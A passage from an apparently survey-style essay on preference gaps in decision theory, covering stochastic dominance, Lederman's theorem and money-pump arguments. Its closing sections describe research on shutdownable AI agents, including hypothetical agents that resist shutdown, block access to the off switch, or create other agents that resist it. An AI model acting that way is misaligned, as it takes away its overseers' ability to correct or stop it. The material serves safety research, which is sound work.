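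Ralf Bader argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that stochastic dominance should govern such choices even when some outcomes are not comparable. Both gambles give the woman a 50% chance of a job at least as good as A, but only the sweetened one gives her any chance of a job at least as good as A+. The same is true of B and B+. This argument doesn't rely on expected utility, so Schoenfield's charge of an "expected-value fetish" does not apply to it, as Lederman agrees. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears add in *Share the Sugar* (2024), an early version of their paper on artists and bankers, that theories designed for people who dislike risk also satisfy stochastic dominance. Rejecting stochastic dominance is therefore much more radical than rejecting expected utility.

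### Stating stochastic dominance correctly

The usual definition of stochastic dominance needs the repair described earlier, which pairs up equal portions of the two gambles' probability. The principle is supposed to combine the idea that only the chances of outcomes matter with the idea that a gamble that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Many theorists, including Bader, assumed that whenever one gamble dominates another under the usual definition, one can rearrange the outcomes among the states so that the first is at least as good in every state. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* explains that this is true for sums of money but can fail for outcomes that the chooser can't rank.

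In Russell's example, Inga wants good espresso and a calm place to write, and can't rank one against the other. The Percolator offers both, but one time in three it is closed and she gets neither. Quixote's offers both, only the espresso, or only the calm, each a third of the time.

| Standard | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| At least good espresso | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| At least calm | 2/3 | 2/3 |
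| Espresso or calm | 2/3 | 1 |

The usual definition uses only standards set by a single outcome, as in the first three rows, so the Percolator dominates. Yet going there wastes Inga's day a third of the time, and if a wasted day is bad enough, she should go to Quixote's. One repair is to include standards like the one in the last row, which several outcomes can meet without being comparable to one another. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, Russell shows that this gives the same results as pairing up portions of probability.

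Francis and Gustafsson state the principle in its uncorrected form, but this doesn't affect the dispute about sweetened gambles, because one can pair A+ with A and B+ with B. The sweetened gamble therefore dominates the plain one on the corrected definition too.

### Chancy Sugar and the informed self

The main argument for statewise maximality was that the woman may defer to a better-informed version of herself, who would not prefer the sweetened gamble. Francis and Gustafsson test this idea with a case they call Chancy Sugar. One gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The woman obviously should be indifferent between them now, yet she is certain that her informed self would not be, because one of the two will have given the better job.

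So defenders of deference have to say what its limits are. Perhaps an agent may adopt only her informed self's positive attitudes, which describe how two options are related, and not the negative ones, which describe how they are not. Chancy Sugar counts against this restriction too, since the agent knows that her informed self would prefer one gamble or the other, which sounds like a positive attitude.

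Perhaps she may adopt only attitudes that settle what to choose. Suppose, then, that she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and that a correct bet wins $5 while a wrong one loses $10. She shouldn't bet, even though she knows that her informed self would think one of the bets better than not betting.

These cases don't refute the argument for statewise maximality, which requires only one kind of deference. The woman must be free to lack a preference when she knows she would still lack one with full information, and this doesn't go wrong in any of the cases. But the cases do show that "my informed self would feel this way" is not a sufficient reason, so the defender still has to explain why a lack of preference is special.

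### What it means to care about outcomes

Schoenfield's explanation was that the point of choosing is to get good outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson accept that decision theory should serve our preferences about outcomes, and ask what that means.

A chooser should not always maximize her chance of getting the preferred outcome, because it is often reasonable to accept a 40% chance of a large prize. A better proposal also considers how much she prefers one outcome to the other, and counts a state as neutral where she has no preference. But this proposal implies that a gamble is preferable if it is worse in no state and better in some, and that rule produces the cycle of three gambles described earlier. All three give A+, A and B a one in three chance each, so anyone who considers only the chances will be indifferent among them.

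Doody avoids the cycle because he only permits the choice of such a gamble. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for permitting the choice look just as much like reasons for preferring the gamble. Their own proposal is that anything that counts in favour of a gamble must come from something that counts in favour of its outcomes. They apply it to a coin toss between careers:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
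|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The lawyer earns more and the poet finds the work more fulfilling. The sweetened gamble gives more fulfilling work on heads and the plain one does on tails, by the same amount. The plain gamble pays more on heads, but the sweetened gamble pays more on tails, and its advantage there is $2 larger. So the sweetened gamble is better overall for pay, and neither gamble is better overall for fulfilment.

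### An argument from the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the verdict of stochastic dominance, using transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, the chooser can ignore any states in which two gambles have the same outcome. Let W be a job with three fewer units of both pay and free time than the woman's present job, so that it is worse than A and B in every respect. Consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

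| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | W |
| 2 | W | B | A |
| 3 | B | W | A |
| 4 | B | A | W |

Gambles 1 and 2 have the same outcome in state 2 and differ only by exchanging A and W between two equally likely states. Suppose the woman is indifferent to such an exchange when one of the outcomes is better in every respect. Then she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, which exchange W and B, and between 3 and 4, which exchange W and A. By transitivity she is indifferent between 1 and 4. These have the same outcome in state 3, so she can ignore that state, which leaves an exchange of A and B. She is therefore indifferent to whether a coin gives her A on heads and B on tails or the reverse, and Hare's argument succeeds.

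One might object that this argument assumes most of its conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that they assume indifference only where the outcomes are fully comparable, and nobody in the debate had questioned it there. They add that one exception would lead to many others. If the woman minded exchanging A and B, then for any third outcome she would have to mind exchanging it with A or with B, so hardly any reasoning from chances would be reliable.

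A defender of statewise maximality can still accept the first three indifferences, because in each of those comparisons the woman can rank the two outcomes in every state. But she can't rank the outcomes of gambles 1 and 4 in state 1 or in state 2, so the defender can say that she has a gap between those two gambles. Indifference is then no longer transitive. Francis and Gustafsson grant that transitivity may be less compelling for people who accept gaps, but they still find it more compelling than statewise maximality. I think most readers would agree, because little is left of the idea of a ranking without transitivity.

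### Doody's impossibility result

Doody wanted a conflict between principles that neither side could dismiss so easily. He replaced the Never Worse Principle with his more cautious one, under which a chooser need not prefer an option if the alternative is never worse and probably better. He replaced Neutrality with Orthogonal Equipoise, which never compares outcomes in different states. It applies only if the chooser can rank the two options' outcomes in every state. She should then be indifferent if the possible advantages of each option, weighted by their probabilities, come to the same total.

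The example is his earlier choice between paying for the larger of two holiday boxes and rolling a die, which brings the smaller box only on a 1. The larger box now also contains $20, and the fee for it is $2.50. The argument goes through two more options:

| Option | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2–6 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Ski + $17.50 | Ski + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
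| Smaller box and cash | Beach + $17 | Beach + $17 | Ski + $17 | Ski + $17 |
| Smaller box and a draw | Beach | Beach + $20.25 | Ski | Ski + $20.25 |
| Roll | Beach | Ski + $20 | Ski | Beach + $20 |

Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount and independently of the holidays. Then she should prefer each option to the one below it:

1. Paying beats the smaller box and cash. Moving the ski holiday from tails to heads is a fair exchange, and so is moving the beach holiday from heads to tails. After both moves the holidays have traded places, and in each move she could rank the outcomes in every state. So she should be indifferent to the trade, and the extra 50 cents decides.
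2. The cash beats the draw. Both options give her the same holiday in every state, and $17 for certain is more than a five-sixths chance of $20.25, which is worth about $16.88.
3. The draw beats rolling. The two holidays trade places in the states where the die shows 2–6, which again makes no difference, and the draw pays 25 cents more.

Transitivity requires her to prefer paying to rolling. But rolling is never worse than paying and is better five times out of six, so she need not prefer paying under Doody's cautious principle.

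Doody finds two responses promising. People who rank gambles only by their outcomes and chances can reject the cautious principle, but he thinks they must then explain why it seems right. People who compare gambles state by state should reject transitivity. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019), he concedes that this has a drawback, because he considers the argument that people with intransitive preferences can lose money more serious than the same argument about people with gaps in their preferences.

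The unanimity rule does supply an explanation. On any one utility function, one holiday may be much better than the other. If the die shows 1, paying gains her that difference on one side of the coin and loses it on the other, so the two cancel. That leaves only the money, and $17.50 for certain is better than an average of $16.67. The phrase "never worse" hides this because it wrongly suggests that little is at stake in a state where she has a gap.

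Lederman points out that the cautious principle can also fail where the assignment of outcomes to states makes no difference. To illustrate with the woman choosing between jobs, suppose she can take a sure job (1, 1) or a gamble that leaves her in her present job with probability 55% and otherwise gives her (9, −3) or (−3, 9) with equal chances. She can't rank (9, −3) or (−3, 9) against (1, 1), so the gamble never turns out better than the sure job and probably turns out worse. But its average is (1.35, 1.35), so under the unanimity rule she must take it. People who find that absurd have a reason to doubt the unanimity rule, even if they accept Hare's argument about swapping the sides of the coin.

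### Lederman's theorem

Swapping the sides of the coin doesn't help with the toss between A and B, either. If the woman gets B on heads and A on tails, she still prefers neither A nor B to her present job. Independence does bear on the toss, and Lederman proved that Independence conflicts with Negative Dominance. The table gives his proof, with outcomes written as changes in pay and free time. The outcomes in each row are equally likely.

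| Step | Outcomes | Average | Compared with present job | Premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0), (−4, 0) | (0, 0) | Equally good | Neutral about risk in pay |
| 2 | (0, 4), (0, −4) | (0, 0) | Equally good | Neutral about risk in free time |
| 3 | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | (0, 0) | Equally good | Independence |
| 4 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (0, −4) | (0, 1) | Better | More free time is better; independence |
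| 5 | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | (1, 1) | Better | More pay is better; independence |
| 6 | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | (1, 1) | Better | Neutral about risk in each good; independence |

In step 3, a coin flip determines which of the gambles in steps 1 and 2 she faces. Each gamble is exactly as good as her present job, so the combination is too. Step 4 adds four units of free time to (−4, 0), and step 5 adds four units of pay to (0, −4).

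The last step regroups the four outcomes. Half the time, the gamble in step 5 gives her four more units of pay with either no change in free time or four units less. She is neutral about risk in free time, so this half is exactly as good as (4, −2), which is job A. The other half gives her four more units of free time with either no change in pay or four units less, which is exactly as good as (−2, 4), or job B. So the whole gamble is exactly as good as the toss between A and B. By transitivity she prefers the toss to her present job, although she prefers neither A nor B to it, which contradicts Negative Dominance.

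The proof uses independence only to replace part of a gamble with something equally good or better, never to infer a preference between the parts from a preference between the mixtures. It therefore needs only one-way independence, and it doesn't use continuity. A defender of Negative Dominance can't answer the proof by rejecting only the two-way form of the axiom.

For the same reason, the theorem applies to the system that Bonatti and colleagues proposed in 2014, if the chooser has gaps like the woman's and is neutral about risk in each good. Transitivity and their two mixing axioms imply that she prefers the toss. Their sixth axiom then requires her to prefer A or B to her present job, and she prefers neither. Weakening the sixth axiom to Negative Dominance would not save the system. The contradiction described earlier came from applying that axiom to gambles inside other gambles, but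 the theorem uses it only once, on sure outcomes, where Negative Dominance has the same effect.

### Which premises can be weaker

The woman can rank many trades between pay and free time, but the proof requires only that she cannot rank her present job against either job in the toss. Lederman states that suitable amounts exist for any range of exchange rates. But with the even chances used in his proof, both jobs can meet this condition only if her highest rate is more than four times her lowest. Her highest rate is nine times her lowest, so the proof applies to her. A range of four times or less needs a longer proof of the same kind, which assumes that she is neutral about gains and losses larger than any in the toss.

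Risk neutrality isn't essential either. Two conditions on pay are enough, provided they also hold for free time. First, every gamble on pay alone is exactly as good as some sure amount of pay between its best and worst results. Second, every amount between two others is exactly as good as some gamble on those two. People who dislike risk, or who value each extra unit less than the last, can satisfy these conditions. The two sure jobs that result may differ from A and B, but the contradiction returns as long as she has a gap between each of them and her present job.

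Lederman also gives a version of the argument for someone who can't say exactly what a gamble on a single good is worth. Suppose an even chance of gaining or losing four units of pay is better than losing one unit for certain and worse than gaining one, but she can't rank it against amounts near zero, and suppose the same holds for free time. By similar steps, a toss between (4, −1.5) and (−1.5, 4) is better than (−1, −1). This conflicts with Negative Dominance only if she can't rank those jobs against (−1, −1). But most people could rank the first job against (−1, −1), since it brings five more units of pay and only half a unit less free time.

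Lederman shows that without some assumption about gambles on a single good, Negative Dominance is consistent with independence and with the unanimity rule. His construction admits every utility function on which more pay and more free time are never worse. Someone with such preferences can rank hardly any gambles. For example, she couldn't say whether she wanted to take a gamble with an even chance of gaining a hundred units of pay or losing one.

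Dropping independence is not always enough to save Negative Dominance. Lederman proves a second theorem that does not use independence. It assumes that every gamble is exactly as good as some sure outcome. It also assumes that the amount of pay in that outcome depends only on the gamble's chances of different amounts of pay, and likewise for free time. He thinks there is little reason to accept either assumption. In his own theory, gambles like the toss between A and B have no equally good sure outcome.

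### Salary, vacation and overall rankings

Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance, and they have an example in which violating it looks quite sensible. Someone who has accepted a job must choose between a plain package and a mystery package, which is an even chance of two others:

| Package | Salary | Days of vacation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 |
| Mystery, heads | $100,000 | 55 |
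| Mystery, tails | $200,000 | 5 |
| Mystery, average | $150,000 | 30 |

The plain package has a higher salary and more vacation than the mystery package has on average. If the employee values both in proportion to their amount, it seems natural for her to prefer the plain package. Yet she might not prefer it to either of the two packages the mystery package could turn out to be. It is better than the one with 55 days of vacation only if a day is worth less than $3,000 to her, and better than the one with 5 days only if a day is worth more than about $1,333. If her range for the value of a day runs from $1,000 to $4,000, she can't rank the plain package against either, so preferring it to the mystery package violates Negative Dominance.

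This example is harder for Lederman than his own Hard Game because the employee prefers the sure thing, so nobody will suspect her of liking coin tosses. It also complicates the debate about Levi's rule. In the choice among A, B and staying, Levi's followers could say that the toss unsurprisingly beat staying, since staying was forbidden anyway. Here each of the three packages is best at some value in her range, so Levi's rule lets her choose any of them as a sure thing, but not a coin toss between two of them over the third. Lederman called that pattern bizarre. Levi's followers can answer that someone who picks 55 days of vacation may be acting on a value at which that package is best, while the coin toss is not best at any value.

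Francis and Gustafsson describe Negative Dominance as an "overall-ranking fetish". In their view, the employee should care about salary and vacation, and a theory that also requires her to care whether one package is preferable overall makes her care about the ranking for its own sake. Their second example comes from population ethics. Suppose a higher quality of life makes an outcome better, but a large enough difference in population size makes two outcomes incomparable. Compared with the status quo, one outcome has a smaller population, another has a larger one, and both have a higher quality of life. A coin toss between them keeps the average population the same and guarantees a higher quality of life. They think it is clear why the toss is better than the status quo, even though neither outcome is.

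Lederman's full statement of Negative Dominance covers only people who prefer gambles because of the prizes. A defender of independence must therefore hold that a chooser like the woman isn't allowed to be such a person, and must care about features of the gamble as a whole, such as the average salary, which nobody ever receives. Lederman calls this a fetish too, although he would accept it more readily if one outcome were always better than another and it was merely indeterminate which. The toss could then be determinately better than staying even if neither of its outcomes was determinately better than staying.

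I think the two sides disagree about what to combine first. Francis and Gustafsson combine the possible amounts of pay, then the possible amounts of free time, and compare the results. Lederman first combines the pay and free time within each outcome, and where that yields no ranking of the outcomes, he has no basis for ranking the gambles. The order makes no difference for a chooser with a single rate of exchange between pay and free time, but it matters when there are gaps in the chooser's ranking, and neither side has an argument for its order that the other must accept. The salary example still seems to me to favour Francis and Gustafsson, because an adviser who knew all the facts would find it very hard to recommend the mystery package.

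### What each position gives up

| Position | Must she prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one? | Must she prefer the toss to her present job? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rule | Yes | Yes | Statewise maximality, Doody's cautious principle and Negative Dominance |
| Lederman's theory | Yes | No | Statewise maximality and one-way independence |
| Comparison state by state | No | No | Stochastic dominance, and probably transitivity |
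| No gaps | Yes | Yes, whatever her rate of exchange | The view that some hard choices really have no ranking |

The drawbacks of the unanimity rule are better understood than those of Lederman's theory. Economists have worked with the rule for decades, and it requires giving up only principles that people without gaps have no reason to question. Lederman needs independence to fail at step 3 or step 6, and in his theory it fails at both. He finds a failure at step 6 more plausible, because that step merges gambles on one good into jobs that the woman can't rank. He mentions a family of theories of risk that keeps step 3 and lets step 6 fail, but he doesn't know whether it is consistent with the rest of his theory. Either way, he would want an explanation of why independence fails at step 6, and he doesn't have one.

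Giving up transitivity would also help the state-by-state view against Lederman's objection that it conflicts with the ordinary treatment of gambles on pay alone or free time alone, because that objection relies on transitivity too. A defender can say that the woman values each such gamble at its average and still has a gap between the two gambles. Her attitudes to gambles would then no longer form a ranking, so she would need a further rule to choose from a long list.

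Lederman thinks his puzzle only slightly supports the view that rational preferences have no gaps, although that view would allow all the principles to stand. He points out that it is easy to say which of two bundles of one-dollar bills is worth more and hard to say which of two casino gambles is, but the difficulty with the gambles casts no doubt on the comparison of the bundles. Similarly, the relation between gambles might be badly behaved without this having any bearing on whether one career is better than another. He says he can't decide which principle to reject and has no preference among the options.

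## Whether gaps in preference lead to losses over a series of choices

When the woman makes a single choice between two jobs, a preference gap does no harm by her own standards, because she doesn't prefer the job she turns down. Over several choices, it can leave her worse off. Suppose she holds offer A+ and can swap it for B, and later swap B for A. She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so she may make both swaps. She then holds A, which is worse than the A+ she could have kept.

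### The basic money pump

Philosophers call such a series a money pump, since an exploiter could collect a small payment each time round. The usual target is someone whose preferences run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays more. He also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up brings more prestige for only $500 less. Starting with the full professorship, he pays the dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps he is back in his original post and $60 poorer.

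Looking ahead would save him from this version, but not from a better-designed one. Suppose the dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the academic accepts one. The first is to keep the full professorship for $20, the second is the associate post, and the third is the assistant post. If he refuses all three, he keeps the full professorship for nothing. He knows he would accept the third offer, so he would accept the second, because he prefers the associate post to the assistant post. But he prefers the full professorship to the associate post, even after paying $20, so his preferences require him to pay at once for something he already had.

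The woman does not have to make either swap. She could keep A+ or stop at B, so an exploiter who gave her B in the hope of a second swap might only have traded one job for another.

In *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, Peterson (2015) argues that we should reject any theory that merely permits her to make both swaps, since she can know in advance that together they will leave her worse off. His target is prospectism, which lets her act on any utility function that fits her preferences, so she may use u2 for the first swap and u1 for the second. But no single function ranks both swaps as improvements. On u2 she would stop at B, and on u1 she would never give up A+. The loss comes from switching functions between swaps, so prospectism needs an extra rule for series of choices more than it needs replacing.

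One such rule, which Nicolas Espinoza proposed in an unpublished paper that Peterson mentions, is never to swap unless the new option is equally good or better. The economist Truman Bewley also has people keep what they have when they can't rank the alternative. Someone who follows such a rule can seem to have circular preferences. The woman refuses to swap A for B or B for A+, but she accepts A+ in place of A. An observer who took every choice for a preference would conclude that she ranks A above B, B above A+, and A+ above A. But she can never lose by following the rule, because she only moves to jobs she prefers.

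The economist Michael Mandler pointed out in 2005 that intransitive choices need not harm a person with gaps in her preferences, because her choices don't always express preferences. He returned to the subject of preference gaps in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025).

Staying put can also lead to a loss. Suppose the woman has A and can get A+ only by swapping A for B and then B for A+. She refuses the first swap, so she never gets the better job, even if she knows that both swaps are available.

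### Gustafsson's argument from precaution

Gustafsson accepts that the basic money pump is a poor way to exploit anyone. He uses it as a step towards a series of offers that would force a loss on someone with gaps in their preferences.

Suppose the woman knows from the start that swapping A+ for B will lead to a choice between B and A. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A, which is worse than the A+ she could have kept, so at least one of the swaps must have been irrational. Gustafsson argues that it was the first. By the second swap, A+ was no longer available, and he assumes that only the options still open should matter, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the chooser will do later, so the first swap is a mistake even if she would have stopped at B.

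This leads to a rule of precaution. She should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a slightly worse version of it and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it. The rule keeps her out of the basic pump, but it makes her vulnerable to a longer one. Let A− be a job with a quarter of a unit less pay and free time than A. She has A+ and receives up to four offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one:

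| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she should do, according to Gustafsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Offer 2 | Accept, since refusing might lead to A− |
| 2 | A− | Offer 3 | Either |
| 3 | B+ | Offer 4 | Accept, since refusing might lead to B |
| 4 | B | She keeps A+ | Either |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At offer 4 she has no preference between B and A+. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave her with B, which is worse than B+, or with A+, which she doesn't prefer to B+. Precaution therefore requires her to take B+. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between A− and B+, and may take either. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with A−, which is worse than A, or with B+, which she doesn't prefer to A. So she accepts A, although she could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. If her gaps remain after further small payments, an exploiter could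 run many such series in a row and take a large amount from her.

The argument assumes that she knows the whole series in advance and predicts her later choices from her preferences. It also assumes that if a gap survives a slight worsening of one option, it survives some slight worsening of the other. Finally, it assumes that preferences which would force a loss in one possible situation are irrational in every situation, even for people who will never meet an exploiter. Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions like these, which could be false.

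The argument looks weakest at offer 3. If she refuses it, she can still choose to keep A+ by refusing one more offer, so it is odd to accept another job just to protect herself from a choice she doesn't have to make. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on what she expects to do, so it applies even if she is certain that she would keep A+. He thinks that to resist it, she would have to say that taking B at offer 4 would be irrational because of what she had turned down earlier. That would mean giving up separability.

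### Remembering what one has passed up

Thornley replies that choices can depend on past options, and suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. In the basic money pump, a woman who has swapped A+ for B will not then swap B for A. In the longer series, once she has refused B+ she will not accept B, so she can refuse every offer and keep A+.

A drawback of this policy is that what a person may choose depends on which options she has already given up. Suppose two women have the same preferences, and both hold B and can swap it for A. One gave up A+ to get B, and the other was never offered A+. The policy forbids only the first woman from swapping, although both face the same options. Gustafsson regards the lost chance of A+ as a sunk cost, which should no more affect the first woman's choice than money she has already spent.

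He considers six ways of being resolute (making a plan and sticking to it) and finds problems with all of them. Someone who follows a plan she would now prefer to abandon acts against her own preferences. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she in effect admits that the old ones were at fault. If she makes herself unable to deviate, she uses an option that wasn't available in the original example.

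These objections are strong when the plan conflicts with a preference, as it does for the academic with circular preferences. They don't apply to someone who follows a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach, and he concedes that it would defeat his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he denies that it does. At offer 4 the woman doesn't prefer A+ to B, so he can't see what would be irrational about taking B.

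Abandoning a plan may not be irrational, but the woman doesn't need to show that everyone must stick to one. She only needs to be able to stick to hers and to know that she will. She gives up nothing she would prefer by doing so. Accepting a worse job to avoid a mistake she is certain she won't make seems less rational than remembering what she turned down.

### Petersen's choice rule

Someone who plans ahead but ignores the past can still end up with a loss. At the start of the basic pump, the woman can see that her three plans would leave her with A+, B or A. She rules out the plan that leads to A because A is worse than A+, and she might decide on B. Once she has B, however, she can only keep it or swap it for A, and neither is worse than the other. If she plans afresh at that point, she may swap B for A.

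Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (a different author from Martin Peterson, the critic of prospectism), combines planning with memory in a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. It has two parts:

- At each point, the chooser strikes out every plan that is worse than another plan still open to her, and then any plan exactly as good as one she has struck out.
- Among the plans that remain, she may follow any that was not worse than another of these plans at an earlier point.

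Once the woman has given up A+ for B, swapping B for A passes the first test but fails the second, because ending up with A was worse than keeping A+ when she started. The rule also covers the case where she starts with job A and can reach A+ only by swapping A for B and then B for A+. Staying with A is worse than making both swaps, so she must make the first. She may then keep B or go on to A+. The second test never makes her choose against a preference, since it only decides between plans that the first test allows.

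Petersen proved that if a chooser follows this rule, her preferences never force her into a sure loss, and she never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain when she has a choice. The proof requires only that her preferences contain no circle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. They don't have to be transitive.

The guarantee extends to series of choices that depend partly on chance. If the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it, she only needs to pick an acceptable plan at each point. If the probability does depend on her plans, the guarantee holds provided she also predicts her own later choices. Petersen shows that the first part of the rule would not be enough for someone who reasons backwards from those predictions.

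This is consistent with Gustafsson's result, because Petersen's rule takes earlier options into account and so violates separability. By following the rule, someone with gaps in their preferences can avoid every loss of this kind without filling those gaps. Separability on its own is a less compelling requirement than not losing money.

The guarantee covers only offers that the chooser has considered. Suppose she turns down A+ for B, and her employer then unexpectedly withdraws B, leaving only A. She ends up worse off than if she had taken A+, but someone with a complete ranking that put B first would have done the same.

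### Whether she ends up acting as if she had no gaps

A more troubling problem is that the gaps might stop affecting the woman's choices. After giving up A+ for B, she will always refuse A, just like someone who prefers B to A. Each choice rules out more options, and after enough choices an observer might be unable to tell her from a person with a complete ranking.

Petersen calls this worry "trammelling". For cases where the chooser knows what lies ahead, he answers that predictable behaviour is not the same as a preference. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water.

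In the job example, the rule leaves the woman more freedom than the worry suggests. If she can move freely among A+, A, B and her present job, she can't take A after passing up A+, but she may still end up in her present job. No single rate of exchange between pay and free time ranks that job above both A+ and B, so she isn't acting like someone with a complete ranking. If her plans can include tossing a coin, however, she must give up her present job, because the unanimity rule ranks a toss between A+ and B above it.

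Offers she hadn't foreseen can limit her freedom further. Petersen proved that her choices among incomparable options stay open if these offers involve only outcomes she already knew about. If they bring new outcomes, some of her choices may become fixed. But he shows that when the outcomes fall into separate groups, with comparisons only inside each group, she can always choose freely from a set containing at least one outcome from each group.

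That limit doesn't apply to the woman, because her jobs don't fall into separate groups. A weaker result of Petersen's shows that, even after unforeseen offers, she can choose freely whenever her current options are all incomparable and none is worse than anything she could have had.

### Subagents with a veto

AI researchers have also studied this question, because some of them want to build agents with preference gaps. According to Petersen, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such agents choose plans worse than others available to them. Wentworth and Lorell model an agent as a committee of subagents, each of which has a complete ranking and can veto any change.

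We can model the woman as a committee of two, with one member who cares about u1 and another who cares about u2. Suppose she has her present job, and a fair coin will decide whether she receives offer A or offer B. If the members wait for the result, the u2 member vetoes A, the u1 member vetoes B, and she stays where she is. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects a score of 4 instead of 0, so both want the agreement. The woman then acts as if a unit of pay were worth exactly one unit of free time.

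More generally, if the members can also agree to randomize, any agreement that can't be improved for both of them maximizes some weighted average of u1 and u2, by the same geometric argument that supports Levi's rule. This average is a single utility function, so a committee that makes every worthwhile deal behaves as though its preferences were complete.

One objection is that the loss comes from the vetoes, and an agent with gaps need not give anyone a veto. Under Petersen's rule, the woman compares whole plans before the coin lands:

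| Plan | Expected u1 | Expected u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | 4 | 4 |
| Accept only A | 5 | −1 |
| Accept only B | −1 | 5 |

Refusing both is worse than accepting either, so she rules it out. She can't rank the three remaining plans. Whichever she picks, her behaviour will fit some complete ranking, but she doesn't need to have that ranking to avoid the loss.

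One could also dispute that refusing both offers is a loss. The agreement amounts to the coin toss between A and B, and anyone who accepts Negative Dominance denies that the toss is better than her present job. The argument for completing her preferences therefore depends on the unanimity rule or a similar rule.

In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the distinction between what an agent must do and what it happens to do doesn't help an engineer. Suppose an agent is free to choose between a plan on which people switch it off and one on which they don't. If it picks the second and then stops anyone from reaching the switch, people can't switch it off, even though it could have picked the first.

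### Using gaps to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has developed the most detailed proposal for agents with preference gaps. An agent can achieve many goals more easily if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. An agent exactly indifferent about when it is switched off would have no such reason, but the slightest improvement to a longer run would make it prefer that run. An agent with a preference gap between shorter and longer runs can still lack a preference after the longer one is improved.

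In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. On his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X over Y, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. Wentworth's objection might seem to apply here, since an agent that chooses at random between run lengths might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent will never be certain how long it will run, so it will always be choosing between gambles that give some chance to every length.

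To predict how preference gaps between different lengths affect behaviour in these gambles, he adds the principle that an agent with no preference among a gamble's possible results will not give up anything to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no preference among the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

In his example, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

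| Option | Chance of a short run | Paperclips if short | Chance of a long run | Paperclips if long | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown is better whether the run is short or long, so the agent allows it. He proves that such an agent never resists if, for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown covers the same lengths, is at least as good at each, and is better at one.

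Thornley's principle about costly changes is stronger than anything the unanimity rule implies. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of A+ or B+, and another gives a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. The principle requires the woman to prefer the first gamble, because she has no preference between A+ and B+ and the second gives worse versions of both. But the first scores 5 on both functions, while the second scores 8.8 on u1 and −0.8 on u2, so the unanimity rule doesn't rank them. A person might reasonably accept worse versions of two careers she can't rank in order to make one of them more likely. For an artificial agent, what matters is whether training can produce the behaviour the principle requires, and Thornley thinks ordinary training will encourage it.

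Thornley treats money pumps in the same practical way. An agent might fill the gaps in its preferences to avoid losses, but it will have no reason to if it can make plans and stick to them. It doesn't matter to an engineer whether some philosophers would call that irrational. Although the proposal begins with gaps, he says that the agent's preferences will be complete in the choices it faces. It will act like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

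In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland, Roman and colleagues (2026) tested a way of training agents to do this. The agent plays the same task many times without remembering which run lengths it has chosen, and its reward shrinks as it repeats a length, so its best strategy is to choose lengths at random. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on choices between runs of fixed length. They then gave the models a new kind of problem, in which a model could make a longer run more likely, but doing so would lower its score at every length.

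| Model | Average probability of paying for a longer run, before and after | Problems where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

The training carried over to gambles the models had not practised on, as Thornley's argument requires. But under his theory the agent should never accept a loss, and the trained models still gave doing so a probability of about a quarter. Llama also overgeneralised and became less likely to lengthen a run even when this improved its score at every length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal alone doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents that would resist shutdown, though the agent wouldn't accept a loss to keep this secret.

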